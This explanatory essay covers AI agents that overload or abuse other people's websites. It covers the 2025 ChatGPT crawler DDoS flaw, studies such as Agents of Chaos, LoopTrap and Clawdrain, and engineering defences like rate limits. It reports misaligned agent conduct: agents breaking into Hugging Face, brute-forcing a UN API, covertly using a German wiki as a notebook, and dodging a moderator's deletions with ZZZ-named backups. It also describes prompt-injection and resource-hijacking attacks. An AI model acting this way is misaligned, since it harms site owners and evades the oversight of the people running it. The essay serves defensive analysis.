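# Built-in limits on flooding and abuse in AI agents, and who is responsible when they are missing

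## The 2025 ChatGPT crawler flaw and the question it raised

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools, without a person approving each one. Agents visit websites, send messages and edit shared pages, so they often use computers whose owners never agreed to deal with them. An agent that sends too much traffic can slow or stop those computers, even if nobody intended it to. Some people therefore think agents should come with their own checks against overloading or abusing other systems. Others think agents need nothing special, because ordinary software engineering has supplied such checks for decades.

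In January 2025, Benjamin Flesch, a security researcher in Germany, described a flaw in ChatGPT that let someone without an account make OpenAI's computers send a burst of requests to any website they chose. It took only one message to a service behind the chatbot. The figure that circulated was 20 to 5,000 or more requests per second, which Qrator's *How ChatGPT accidentally became a DDoS weapon* (2025) repeats from the technology news site The Register.

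### How one message became a flood

When someone opens a web page, the browser sends a web request, a short message that names an address and requests the content there from a computer called the server. Each response uses a little of the server's processing time and bandwidth. A denial-of-service attack sends so many requests that the server has no capacity left for real visitors. Attackers often spread the requests over many machines, which makes the attack "distributed" (a DDoS) and harder to block. In its coverage of Flesch's finding, BGR (2025) explained that these attacks typically shut a site down by sending it too much traffic.

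On the programmers' forum Hacker News, where he writes as bflesch, Flesch explained that the service he examined looks up the titles of web pages that ChatGPT cites in its answers. The service took a list of links and sent OpenAI's crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, to every one. Flesch spotted the weakness in about ten minutes by watching the traffic between his own browser and ChatGPT.

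Flesch described the flaw in an advisory, which the AI Incident Database (2025) reprints as *ChatGPT Crawler Reflective DDOS Vulnerability*. The service did not limit how many links a sender could list or check whether they led to the same site, although anyone can write thousands of different addresses for one site. The crawler then requested every link at almost the same moment, and it kept going even when a site's firewall refused a request. Romero (2025), in *OpenAI?*, quotes Flesch asking why the crawler did not treat two addresses under one domain name as one website, and why it tried the second immediately after the first had failed. OpenAI's cache, its store of results already fetched, did discard duplicates. Flesch took this as a sign that somebody had once thought of the problem, but by January 2025 the check no longer protected anyone.

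Security researchers call this kind of attack "reflected" because the attacker sends a small message to OpenAI and the victim sees requests only from OpenAI's machines. The requests would probably arrive from about 20 internet addresses at once, according to Dataconomy's *Can ChatGPT be used for DDoS attacks* (2025), and Flesch saw the crawler move to new ranges of addresses in Microsoft's Azure cloud while he was testing. A site owner who blocked some of the addresses would still receive requests from the rest.

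The largest numbers should be treated with care, because Flesch's published demonstration used 50 links and he ran his tests against his own server. The figure of 5,000 also appears in his forum comments, where he added that he had not looked for the upper limit because he might have harmed OpenAI. Since the service made one request per link, an attacker would have to keep sending lists to sustain a flood, though that takes almost no resources. One reader asked whether 5,000 requests was a lot for a modern server. Flesch replied that he was no expert on such attacks, but that the requests arrived together and each could download up to 10 megabytes. If all 5,000 did, the site would have to send about 50 gigabytes, which a large platform could absorb but a small site on cheap hosting probably could not. The published accounts describe no confirmed attack on a real site, though another reader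 suspected that something similar had recently hit one of his.

Flesch rated the flaw 8.6 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the security industry's usual scale. An attacker could exploit it over the network with little effort, without a login and without tricking anyone into clicking. It did not expose or alter data, but it could make a website unavailable. The score also reflects a "changed scope", meaning that the damage falls on a system other than the faulty one. An otherwise identical flaw that harmed only OpenAI's own service would score 7.5. BeyondMachines' *Flaw in ChatGPT API enables reflective DDoS attacks* repeats Flesch's rating and notes that the flaw has no CVE number, the identifier used in the industry's public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

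Flesch then spent a week trying to reach somebody who would fix it. By his account, OpenAI never responded on its security-reporting platform, its published security e-mail address was out of use, and its support desk sent an AI-written reply pointing to an FAQ page. Microsoft's security team acknowledged his report, then closed the case by form letter half an hour later. He also tried Cloudflare, which relays traffic to ChatGPT, but the staff who screen its reports filed his as "informative" and would not pass it on. As of 10 January, neither OpenAI nor Microsoft had acknowledged the defect.

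OpenAI later disabled the service, according to CyberScoop's *‘Severe’ bug in ChatGPT’s API could be used to DDoS websites*, and Flesch's demonstration stopped working. He dates the change to when programmers began discussing his advisory on Hacker News. One of them fairly objected that a week is a short time to wait for a large company to answer. Still, publicity quickly got the service disabled after nine kinds of private report had failed to.

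### Two remarks that pull apart

Flesch made two remarks to The Register about what had gone wrong, both of which Dataconomy paraphrases. In one, he suspected that the service was an experiment with OpenAI's agents and asked, in effect, why an agent would come without built-in security. On Hacker News he asked more bluntly why nobody had given OpenAI's "AI Agent" any rate limiting, a cap on how many actions it may take in a given time.

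He also said that none of this was new. Programmers had been writing such checks for years, and established practice normally keeps this kind of flaw out of finished software. OpenAI's crawler, like Google's, had visited websites for years, and site owners soon block a crawler that does not limit its requests.

The two remarks seem connected in Flesch's reasoning, even though the first looks irrelevant if the second is right, since a competent programmer could have added any security an agent needed. The omission was so basic that he could not imagine a well-paid Silicon Valley engineer designing the service this way, so he looked for another explanation.

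That explanation is a guess. Flesch, commenting as bflesch, labelled it "Speculation", and in another comment he supposed that nobody outside would ever know. His evidence was a second defect. When he submitted a request for the opening words of the American constitution in place of a link, the service returned "We the people". This is known as prompt injection: a language model follows text as a command when the program should have handled it only as data. Flesch also considered using the service to map OpenAI's internal network, but gave up when he realised that it would invent a page title for any address he supplied.

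Both findings suggest that a language model handled the input at some point, but neither shows that the model decided which pages to fetch. Making such decisions is what separates an agent from an ordinary program that contains a model. The definition in a Google paper on agent security, collected by the programmer Simon Willison (Willison (2025), in *An Introduction to Google’s Approach to AI Agent Security*), likewise requires a system that makes decisions and takes autonomous actions towards a user's goals. A few lines of conventional code could have fetched every link while a model only wrote the titles, and no published account establishes whether that happened.

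The comparison with Google's crawler is also less exact than Flesch made it sound. The requests in his server's logs carried the name ChatGPT-User. OpenAI tells website owners that this program visits pages at a user's request rather than crawling the web automatically, and that robots.txt, the file that sets a site's rules for crawlers, may therefore not apply to it. But the flaw let a stranger trigger the program without asking ChatGPT anything. The load it can cause is an old problem. Crawlers were already overloading servers in 1994, as *Crawlers, adversaries, and exclusions* recounts, and robots.txt was a response to that.

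Readers in bflesch's thread disagreed about how simple the fix was. One wrote that anyone who can't throttle their own outgoing requests should not send any. Another had heard too many outsiders call a problem trivial when insiders had been thinking about it for years. A third wondered whether the service might need long lists, since ChatGPT could draw on hundreds of sites and thousands of pages to answer a complicated question. That is a reasonable concern about capping the length of the list, but it applies much less to a cap on requests to any one site, which would have stopped the flood just as well.

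### Harm to strangers and the owner's own bills

Some of the coverage mixed two kinds of damage. SiliconANGLE's *ChatGPT API vulnerability could enable large-scale DDoS attacks, security researcher warns* (2025) quotes Elad Schulman, the head of Lasso Security, an AI security company that sells protection for chatbots. He listed "denial of wallet" next to denial of service. In a denial of wallet, the attacker runs up the bill of whoever operates a chatbot, and Schulman said that a month's budget could be used up in a day. The operator bears that loss, can see it on an invoice and has a strong reason to prevent it. Flesch's flood instead hits the website of a third party who did not build the software, does not run it and may never have used it.

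This difference may help explain OpenAI's silence. One commenter in the same thread said he could see why the company felt no urgency, since its crawler was only the instrument of the attack and the victims were other people's websites. Another replied that OpenAI had a selfish reason to act, because a crawler that behaves like this ends up on blocklists.

An operator's own costs protect third parties to some extent. A hobbyist who pays for each action an agent takes will notice when it takes 5,000, and will probably stop it. This protection weakens as the operator's budget grows. Flesch supposed that OpenAI would hardly notice the extra traffic, and that with such a large Azure account, the only limit might be the capacity of Microsoft's cloud. A spending cap that suits the operator can therefore allow far more traffic than the receiving site can handle.

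Other safeguards protect the agent's user. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes checks built into ChatGPT for when it opens a web address, which are meant to stop an attacker from smuggling out private data inside the address. An agent could pass all of these checks and still send a small website more requests than the site can answer.

### What "built-in" can mean

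An AI model on its own produces text. To fetch a page, it needs a harness, the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls, keeps its records and can refuse or delay an action. Engineers tend to count the harness as part of the agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes evaluating an agent as evaluating the harness and model together, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines an agent as the model plus everything around it that lets it act. Under this usage, a safeguard built into an agent can be in the model or in the harness.

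A safeguard in the code is a fixed limit, which applies whatever the model decides. For example, the harness might count the requests to each website and hold back any beyond ten per minute. The model itself can also have learned restraint, a tendency, from training or instructions, to avoid burdening or abusing others. Given 5,000 links to one small website, a model with that tendency would read a few pages and stop, or ask the user whether the rest were worth reading.

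Flesch complained that the crawler should have "recognized" a single site behind many addresses. The word "recognized" suggests a request for judgement, but the request could also be for a simple rule, since a line of code that compares domain names would satisfy it.

*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, by Díaz and Olive (2025) of Google's security staff, recommends combining deterministic controls, which are rules that give the same answer every time, with defences that depend on a model's reasoning. Google's guidance for people who build agents with its development kit is stricter, and places hard guarantees outside the model. For example, an instruction never to refund more than the total of an order is a "soft constraint", because an attacker may get round it by prompt injection and a new version of the model may follow it less reliably.

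The two camps may therefore disagree less than they seem to. Someone who wants agents to have built-in security may be thinking of a cap on requests in the harness, and someone who trusts ordinary engineering would add the same cap as good practice. They are more likely to disagree about harms that no counter can detect, because whether messages are abusive or welcome doesn't depend only on how many there are.

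Supporters of built-in safeguards point out that an agent chooses its actions while it runs, so its developer cannot foresee them all, and the person who gives it a task may know nothing about servers. If someone has to remember to add a check, it will sometimes be missing, so they want agents to come with checks already switched on. They also want some of the safeguards built into the model, where they can cover situations that nobody wrote a rule for.

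Those who think ordinary engineering is enough argue that every request an agent sends passes through conventional software, where programmers have long known how to count, merge and delay requests. The load on a server is the same whether a model or a simple loop produced it. They would add that OpenAI's failure was one of routine quality control, and that the remedy is to carry out those routine checks.

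## How agents come to overload or spam other people's systems

An agent works in steps. In each step the model picks an action, the harness carries it out, and the model reads the result before picking the next. A step may send nothing to the outside world, or one request, or hundreds. A simple formula gives the average load that a group of agents puts on one website:

requests per second = agents running × requests per step ÷ seconds per step

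Suppose ten agents each send a site three requests per step, and each step takes 15 seconds. Together they send 10 × 3 ÷ 15 = 2 requests per second, which almost any site can handle. A thousand such agents send 200 per second, which could take down a small site on cheap hosting. This calculation gives an average, so it understates bursts. It also leaves out how long the agents run, which determines how much bandwidth, storage and staff time they use up in total.

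Messages and edits need a different measure, because a person usually has to read them. A server stores an edit in a fraction of a second, but a volunteer may need half a minute to check and remove it. Agents can therefore overwhelm a small community at a rate that hardly shows up in the server's statistics.

### One instruction that becomes many requests

An agent can open forty pages to answer one question. If all the pages are on one site, that site gets forty requests within seconds, instead of the one it would get if each page were on a different site. Programmers call this multiplication of requests "fan-out", and the ChatGPT crawler flaw of 2025 was an extreme case.

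Some agents can also hand parts of a job to other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions that the company switches this feature on for a fraction of its training and test runs. If an agent splits a user's question among five other agents and each opens forty pages, that question produces 200 requests, but the user sees only the answer.

People often use agents because they can fan out, or send many requests at once, to do jobs that would be tedious by hand, such as opening 200 pages. Fan-out becomes harmful when the software doesn't count how many of the requests go to the same system.

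### Retrying after a failure

When a request fails, most programs try again, because many faults last only a moment. But if the server failed because it was overloaded, every retry adds to the overload. Retries also multiply when several layers of software each retry. If a page-fetching tool tries three times before it reports an error, and the model calls the tool three times before giving up, the server gets nine requests for one page.

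Ordinary retries repeat the same request, but an agent can change the request each time, so it may not run out of things to try. The United Nations' trade and development agency, UNCTAD, publishes statistics through a web service that expects requests in a particular form. Rowan H-J (2026), in *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields*, counted more than 16,500 scans of the service between 13 April and 19 June 2026. The agents sent these requests through an outside scanning service and were probably looking for figures on trade and productive capacity. They guessed at the names of data fields until some guesses worked.

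Rowan H-J thought it "highly likely" that the agents were OpenAI's, because they shared internet addresses with agents that OpenAI had already acknowledged and used labels such as CHATGPTTEST1. According to Arete News' *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026), OpenAI notified UNCTAD of more than 16,000 instances, and UNCTAD called for mandatory reporting of such events.

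Over the whole period the scans averaged about 240 a day, or one every six minutes, which is unlikely to strain a public statistics service. How the requests arose matters more than their volume. The agents kept changing what they asked for, so a rule against repeating a failed request would have missed many of them.

### Loops with no stopping rule

Some instructions specify when an agent should act but not when it should stop. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it repeatedly replied to messages it had already answered. Over several days of adjustment, the researchers first asked it to work out its own way of tracking replies and finally restricted it to unread messages.

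Their study used six agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools and messaging services. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine. It had long-term memory, an email account, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of the shell, a text interface for running commands. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks talking to the agents, and many of them tried to make the agents misbehave.

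A researcher who did not own the agents tried four times to trap them in a loop. In the first attempt, an agent had to keep checking its files until nothing changed. It stopped after about three minutes, as it should. Next, the researcher asked it to record the time of each check in the same file it was monitoring, so that every check would create a new change. The agent started two background programs with no condition for ending and said the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, the agent correctly listed wasted resources among the problems, but it left both programs running and offered to build a larger version.

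In the third attempt, an agent was confused for six minutes, mistaking its own messages for those of a second copy of itself. In the last, the researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages and always add a follow-up question. They continued for about an hour before ending the exchange themselves. By then they had designed a protocol for working together, which nobody had requested, and one had scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

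These loops used up the owners' computing power and did not affect outsiders, but the background programs would worry a website owner. A model takes seconds to produce each step, which normally limits how fast an agent can send requests. A program that the model has written and left running doesn't have this limit. If it checked a web page once a second, it would send 86,400 requests a day, long after the conversation that started it had ended.

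Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, and did not measure how often they do. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice against letting several people share an agent. The agents were surprisingly passive. They seldom scheduled work unless their owner told them to, and usually waited for detailed instructions.

In the study's denial-of-service case, a researcher asked two agents to remember all their conversations with her, and each began a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and the mail server stopped working after the tenth. The agents were at fault for letting a stranger use up storage without warning the owner. But the server's failure is weaker evidence about agents, because large attachments can fill a small mail server whether or not an agent reads them.

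### Tasks that cannot be finished

An agent can also have a clear goal and no way to reach it. OpenAI's technical report on its July 2026 incident describes a training task from 8 May in which an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so it could not open them. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent spent a long time looking for a way round the problem instead of reporting it.

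The same thing happened on a larger scale with ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on an improvised message board that July. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods as they spent more effort.

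Many of the agents kept working after they had found the answer. They had read about the test online and concluded that the grading program would also check how they found the answer, so some continued for days. OpenAI's own version of the grader did not check this, and the extra work did not raise their scores.

In July 2026, agents searching for solutions to this test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, investigated the intrusion. It counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that 700 of them joined the attack.

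Training persistence out of agents altogether would be hard, because customers want an agent that gets past a broken link or a confusing form. While working on a task, an agent may not be able to tell a difficult problem from an impossible one. If it mistakes an impossible problem for a difficult one and keeps trying, some of the harm falls on whichever outside systems it tries next.

### Many agents on one target

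Developers often run hundreds or thousands of copies of a model at once on similar tasks. Because the copies have the same training, they are likely to make similar choices, so if one finds a website useful, others probably will too. The site can then receive far more traffic than it can handle, even if each copy sends only a moderate number of requests.

One of OpenAI's own systems failed in this way. The company gave its agents a shared service for downloading software packages, which they also used to exchange messages. The service stopped working late on 4 July 2026, after sustained heavy activity by the agents. OpenAI's technical report says that a monitoring tool had flagged unusual activity a week earlier, and that staff traced this to an ExploitGym run and decided they did not need to stop it.

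OpenAI owned both the agents and the service they overloaded, which made this outage easier to deal with than most. It received an alert the next day, took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. An outside website owner can see only the incoming traffic and cannot switch off the agents.

Agents can also attract more agents to a site by leaving useful material there. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) asks how so many agents came to choose the same obscure website. He suggests that training may have rewarded agents for using it, so that later ones already knew where to look, and he wants OpenAI to confirm or deny this. If he is right, a developer could not predict the load on a site by studying one agent on its own.

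The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, has accused OpenAI's agents of flooding its servers with requests and editing private wikis, according to TechSpot's *Wikipedia says rogue AI agents from OpenAI edited its private wikis*.

### Other people's websites as notebooks

Unless the harness saves its notes, an agent loses them when its session ends. An agent can use any website that accepts text from visitors as a substitute memory, and other agents can read what it wrote there. OpenAI says that unauthorised communication between its agents often began when one agent left a note, usually for its own use, and others found it.

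The largest known case involved DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that people had edited only about 20 times in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts there under more than 3,700 names, citing an investigation by independent researchers called the Nightingale Collective. The agents used the wiki to share answers and links for timed tasks that involved looking things up on the web.

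The edits began on 24 May 2026, and a moderator started cleaning up on 2 June. According to Willison's timeline, about 13,000 of them came in the week starting 16 June. That is an average of one every 47 seconds, a trivial load even for an old server, but a volunteer who spent 30 seconds on each edit would have needed about 108 hours to deal with that week's edits.

The agents also made the cleanup harder. On 19 June they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and they began making backup copies with names starting with ZZZ so that they would be deleted last. These agents detected a person's objection and worked around it, whereas the 2025 crawler had only failed to react to refusals. Apart from a short burst at the start of July, the editing stopped on 22 June, a day after visitors from OpenAI's network first browsed the site.

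Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that agents requested one Vanderbilt University campus news address tens of thousands of times. These requests put the agents' queries to an FBI crime database, along with somebody's access key, into a log that the university displayed publicly. It isn't clear whether the agents were using the log to keep notes or the text ended up there as a side effect.

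Nolan does not say how long this took, so the load is unclear. Fifty thousand requests would average fewer than two a minute over three weeks, but more than 80 a second over ten minutes. The report mentions no outage at Vanderbilt.

Most of the other known cases are small. Agents made close to 30 edits to a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July, and they left more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites while working on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. By 10 September, volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), but most of the finds were a handful of posts and many lacked independent confirmation. The German wiki case was unusually large, but the owners of these small sites had not agreed to store notes for someone else's agents either.

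### Messages that nobody wanted

One agent can be a burden without sending much. Wikipedia's volunteer editors banned an AI agent that belonged to a man named Jacobs, and the agent then wrote about the experience. Gizmodo reports that Jacobs called the ban an "overreaction" and objected to the editors' attempts to stop the agent with a kill switch and find out who was running it. The editors had to spend time dealing with this one agent, and a limit on edits might not have helped, since they also had to decide whether they wanted its contributions.

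*Agents of Chaos* describes a similar case. The researchers gave their agents the names of colleagues and told them to send greetings by email. One agent later wrote an account of its first week of emailing and published it on Discord and on a social network for AI agents. The account named six of the researchers without their consent, and one of them complained that this felt like a violation of his privacy. No rate limit would have prevented this, because the agent published only one document.

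Models do sometimes treat contacting strangers as needing permission. OpenAI quotes an exchange from July 2026 in which an agent proposed sending "ONE polite email" to the owner of a dataset and asked the other agents to consent or veto. One of them rejected the proposal. The agents were worried about tricking the owner, which is a separate concern from taking up the owner's time.

### Outsiders who make an agent waste resources

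An outsider can deliberately cause several of these problems by planting text that the agent will read while it works. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used such text to make agents treat a finished task as incomplete. It tested agents built on eight language models, with tasks drawn from a set of 60. The planted text made agents take 3.57 times as many steps on average, and 25 times as many in the worst case. Tasks with an answer that the agent could check, such as math problems, were harder to prolong than open-ended ones.

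The agents in the main experiments used simulated tools, so they sent no traffic to real websites. On the open web, this kind of attack would make an agent run longer but wouldn't make it send requests any faster. A site that would normally receive 20 requests during a task might receive about 70. An attacker who wanted to knock the site offline would still need many agents at once.

Add-ons can also cause an agent to overload systems. In *Clawdrain*, Dong and Lu (2026) built an add-on for OpenClaw that put the agent through several rounds of pointless verification before returning a correct result. Across three commercial models, the agent used 2 to 16 times the normal number of tokens, the fragments of text by which providers charge. An owner who checked only the final answer would have had no reason to suspect anything.

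In both studies, the agent's owner is usually the first victim, because the owner pays for the extra computing. These are therefore mainly "denial of wallet" attacks. Third parties are harmed when the wasted steps include requests to their websites, or when the attacker mainly wants access to the owner's accounts.

In *Beyond Direct Access*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this wider problem, which they call resource hijacking. The outsider persuades the agent to use what it already has access to, without obtaining a password or taking over a computer. They tested 900 attack prompts in simulated environments, and the average success rate ranged from 70.0% to 89.6% across four models. For communication channels such as company email and team chat, it ranged from 58% to 96%.

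The figures on communication channels matter most for third parties, because a spammer who can direct a company's agent can send messages from an address that the company's customers trust. The main tests took place in closed environments, so the figures measure how readily the agents comply, not how often criminals try this. They suggest that a spammer would not need many attempts.

### Accident, misaligned behaviour and attack

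Very different failures can produce the same number of unwanted requests. In an accident, the agent does roughly what someone told it to do, but nobody has thought about the volume. One example is the agent that kept answering old emails. Such accidents raise the question of who should have set a limit.

An agent's behaviour is misaligned when it pursues its task in a way that the people responsible for it did not intend. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the German wiki incident in this category. Nobody had told the agents to store answers there, let alone to protect their pages from a moderator. A forgotten limit explains only part of this behaviour, so a full explanation would also need to cover how the developer trained, tested and supervised the agents.

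In an attack, a person deliberately causes the harm by planting text, publishing a malicious add-on or giving the agent a harmful task. Much of the blame lies with that person, but the agent's developer or operator may still have made the attack easy, as OpenAI did with the 2025 crawler.

Several real cases are hard to classify. The agents at Hugging Face used an attacker's methods, but OpenAI says that no human directed them, so they count as misaligned here. The agents that searched the UN's statistics were probably trying to answer the questions they were given. How far they strayed from their instructions depends on what those instructions said about guessing and getting round restrictions.

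How a company classifies an incident can also affect whether the victim hears about it. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI treated the wiki episode as a research matter and the Hugging Face intrusion as a security incident. OpenAI handled the intrusion through its usual security process and disclosed it publicly the day after. It did not publicly acknowledge the wiki episode until September, after outside researchers published their findings, although the agents had stopped editing in early July.

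A website owner can rarely tell the difference from the traffic alone. Axios notes that volunteers could read the agents' posts on most of the newly found sites but could not tell who was running the agents. Even when the operator is known, outsiders may have to rely on that person's account. Jacobs, for example, said only that he "might have suggested" that his agent write about its ban from Wikipedia. Whoever ran the agent usually has the instructions and tool records that could settle such questions.

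## Fixed limits in the software around the model

Some people think ordinary engineering is enough because a program can count requests. If a harness allows 20 requests to a site, it will refuse the 21st every time, even if the model is confused, badly trained or under an attacker's influence. Flesch took this view of the ChatGPT crawler. In his advisory, which the AI Incident Database reprints, he blamed "bad programming practices" and a lack of quality control.

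### Why leave the model out of it?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that a model usually lacks the information it would need to prevent misuse. Their first example is a phishing email, whose text can be harmless because the malicious content is on the page it links to. The model writes the email without access to that page. To guarantee that it never helped phishers, it would have to refuse to write any emails.

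The argument applies quite well to flooding. A request for one web page is as harmless as one email, but it becomes harmful when it is one of 5,000. A model working on one agent's task doesn't have access to the requests a thousand other agents are sending, but a counter shared by all the agents can include them in its total.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about people who misuse models, though, and say their argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and other failures. Most of the defences they recommend, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous links, are at the receiving end, and they accept that these place a heavy burden on everyone else. Their essay therefore supports putting safeguards outside the model, but it doesn't show that the agent's own harness is the right place. A published reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to any blanket rule and recommends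 deciding case by case where safeguards should go.

In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) argue that engineers should treat the model in an agent as an operating system treats any program it runs, as something that may misbehave. Conventional code called a "reference monitor" checks each action the model proposes against a written policy and blocks whatever the policy forbids. It works the same way whether the action came from an attacker's text, a mistake or a goal that nobody intended.

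Written rules have some advantages over trained behaviour. People can read them, and engineers can check the code against them. As long as the enforcement works, tightening a rule also can't undo an earlier protection, whereas retraining a model might. But the eleven real attacks that Christodorescu and colleagues examine mostly involved leaked data or hijacked software, so on flooding their paper offers mainly principles rather than evidence.

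Jeffrey Snover makes a similar point in *AI Safety Is a Category Error* with a program that can answer only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". However clever the model inside it is, the program can do nothing else, because an engineer built it that way. Agents are harder to limit because people buy them to do many things, so the engineer has to decide which to limit and by how much.

### Grouping links and capping lists

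The easiest fix is to clean up the list of links before sending any requests. The harness rewrites each link in a standard form, for instance by putting the site's name in lower case and dropping parts of the address that make no difference. It then removes duplicates and groups the remaining links by host, the part of the address that names the site.

Flesch's demonstration shows why grouping links by host matters more than checking for duplicates. His script produced 50 links to one test site, each with a random port number and a random file name. A duplicate check alone would probably have passed all 50, since no two were likely to match, but grouping by host would have put them all together.

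An attacker can evade per-host limits by creating many host names under one domain, such as a separate name for every link. The harness can apply one limit to the whole domain instead, but some domains hold thousands of unrelated blogs, and an agent reading several of them would have to wait unnecessarily. This is usually tolerable, because it only slows the agent down and doesn't break a website.

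Capping the length of the list takes one more line of code. A separate cap for each site needn't prevent an agent from researching complicated questions, because with a limit of 20 links per site, it could still read 2,000 pages across 100 sites.

Software can also prevent repeated requests for one page by keeping a copy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends storing unchanging web pages so that agents needn't fetch them again, though mainly to save the operator money. This might have helped Vanderbilt University, where Nolan reported tens of thousands of requests for one campus news address. But if the agents added a different query to the address each time, no stored copy would have matched. Counting requests to the site would have detected them either way.

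### The token bucket

Programmers often space requests out with a token bucket. The tokens here are permits to act, not the fragments of text that AI companies charge for. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (2026) gives the standard procedure. The bucket starts full, with b permits, and new permits arrive at a steady rate of r per second, up to a maximum of b. Each action uses up a permit, and when none is left the program discards the action. A harness can instead make the action wait, which is usually better for an agent that needs the page it requested.

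However the agent behaves, the number of actions that get through in t seconds has a ceiling:

actions admitted ≤ b + r × t

The bucket holds at most b permits at the start of any period of length t, and at most r × t more can arrive before the end, so the agent can use at most b + r × t permits in that period.

A common mistake is to choose a bucket of 60 that refills at one per second to allow no more than 60 requests a minute. By the formula, this admits up to 60 + 60 = 120 requests in the first minute. To stay within 60, the developer has to lower both the bucket size and the refill rate, for example to a bucket of 10 that refills at 50 a minute.

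A sender can avoid ever hitting the limit by planning ahead. *Planning Ahead Under Rate Limits* (2026), a paper on scheduling fleets of agents, proves this for a bucket that holds L permits and refills at L per minute. The bucket will never refuse a fleet that uses at most L permits in any 60 seconds. If it did refuse a request s seconds after it was last full, the fleet must have tried to use more than L × (1 + s/60) permits since then. But at most 1 + s/60 one-minute windows are enough to cover that period, and the fleet used at most L permits in each, so it can't have reached that total.

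Suppose OpenAI had given its crawler a bucket for each site, with b = 5 and r = 1 per second, and an attacker had submitted 5,000 links to one small website. Five requests would leave at once, and the other 4,995 would follow at one per second, taking about 83 minutes. With a cap of 20 links as well, the attack would end after 15 seconds. One request per second is a guess at what a small site can handle, but it would noticeably affect very few sites.

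### One limit for the whole fleet

Giving each agent its own bucket does not cap the total number of requests a site receives. About 1,200 agents took part in the unauthorised exchanges that METR investigated in July 2026. If that many agents, each with a bucket of b = 5 and r = 1, sent requests to one site, the site could receive up to 6,000 requests at once, followed by 1,200 per second for as long as the agents ran, even though every agent kept to its limit.

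The agents therefore need to share one bucket per target. With r = 1 for the whole fleet, each of the 1,200 agents can send a site one request about every 20 minutes. This is slow, but starting more agents doesn't increase the site's capacity. If the harness also keeps copies of pages, all the others can reuse a page that one agent has fetched.

Two machines that share a bucket may both check it when one permit is left, and then both use that permit. Programmers prevent this by combining the check and the withdrawal into a single operation that nothing can interrupt.

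A limit shared by several agents can still count the wrong thing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends one bucket for all the agents that use the same API key, the credential by which a model provider recognises a customer. This keeps the customer within its quota with the provider but doesn't protect anyone else, since the customer's agents could use the whole quota to read one small wiki.

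A limit on posts per account name would have failed to stop OpenAI's agents from flooding the German wiki they took over in 2026. They made roughly 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names, an average of fewer than five each. According to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, where OpenAI runs much of its software. A counter shared across the company's agents could have covered nearly all of the edits.

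Even a well-designed shared limit covers only one operator's systems. If ten companies each allow their agents one request per second to the same site, the site can receive ten requests per second, and only the site can measure the total.

### When the other server is struggling

A program that gets an error should wait before retrying, and wait longer after each failure. With pauses of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, five retries take 31 seconds, whereas a program without pauses might make all five within one second. The pauses should also vary randomly. If 1,000 agents fail together and all wait exactly 16 seconds, the server receives 1,000 requests at once, but random waits of up to 16 seconds would spread them out to about 60 per second.

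The number of retries needs a limit too. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), which covers calls to AI models, classes unlimited retries as a "code smell", programmers' slang for a habit that tends to cause trouble later. It recommends setting maximum values for retries, waiting time and output length. Programmers have given similar advice for decades.

A web server that receives too many requests can reply with the code 429 and a "retry-after" notice giving the number of seconds to wait. A well-designed harness then pauses every agent aimed at that server until the time is up, not only the one that received the notice.

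*HiveMind* (2026) describes a proxy that works this way, a program that sits between a group of agents and the outside service they use. It reads such notices from model providers and pauses the agents when their allowance is nearly gone. It also measures how long replies take, slowly raising the number of requests it allows at once while replies are fast and halving that number when they slow down. This method comes from the rules computers use to avoid congestion on the internet. *HiveMind* applies it to companies that sell access to AI models, but it would suit a stranger's website at least as well, because slow replies may be the only sign that a small site is overloaded.

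If a server keeps failing, the harness can stop calling it. Engineers call this a circuit breaker, after the switch that cuts the power when a circuit carries too much current. After, say, five failures in a row, the harness blocks all requests to that server. A few minutes later it lets one through as a test, and it resumes normal traffic only if the test succeeds.

A circuit breaker alone would not have protected the site Flesch describes, because the crawler sent its requests almost simultaneously and thousands would have left before the first refusals came back. With the bucket added, only the first five requests leave at once. The site's firewall refuses them, and the breaker trips before most of the other 4,995 are sent.

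### Budgets for a whole run

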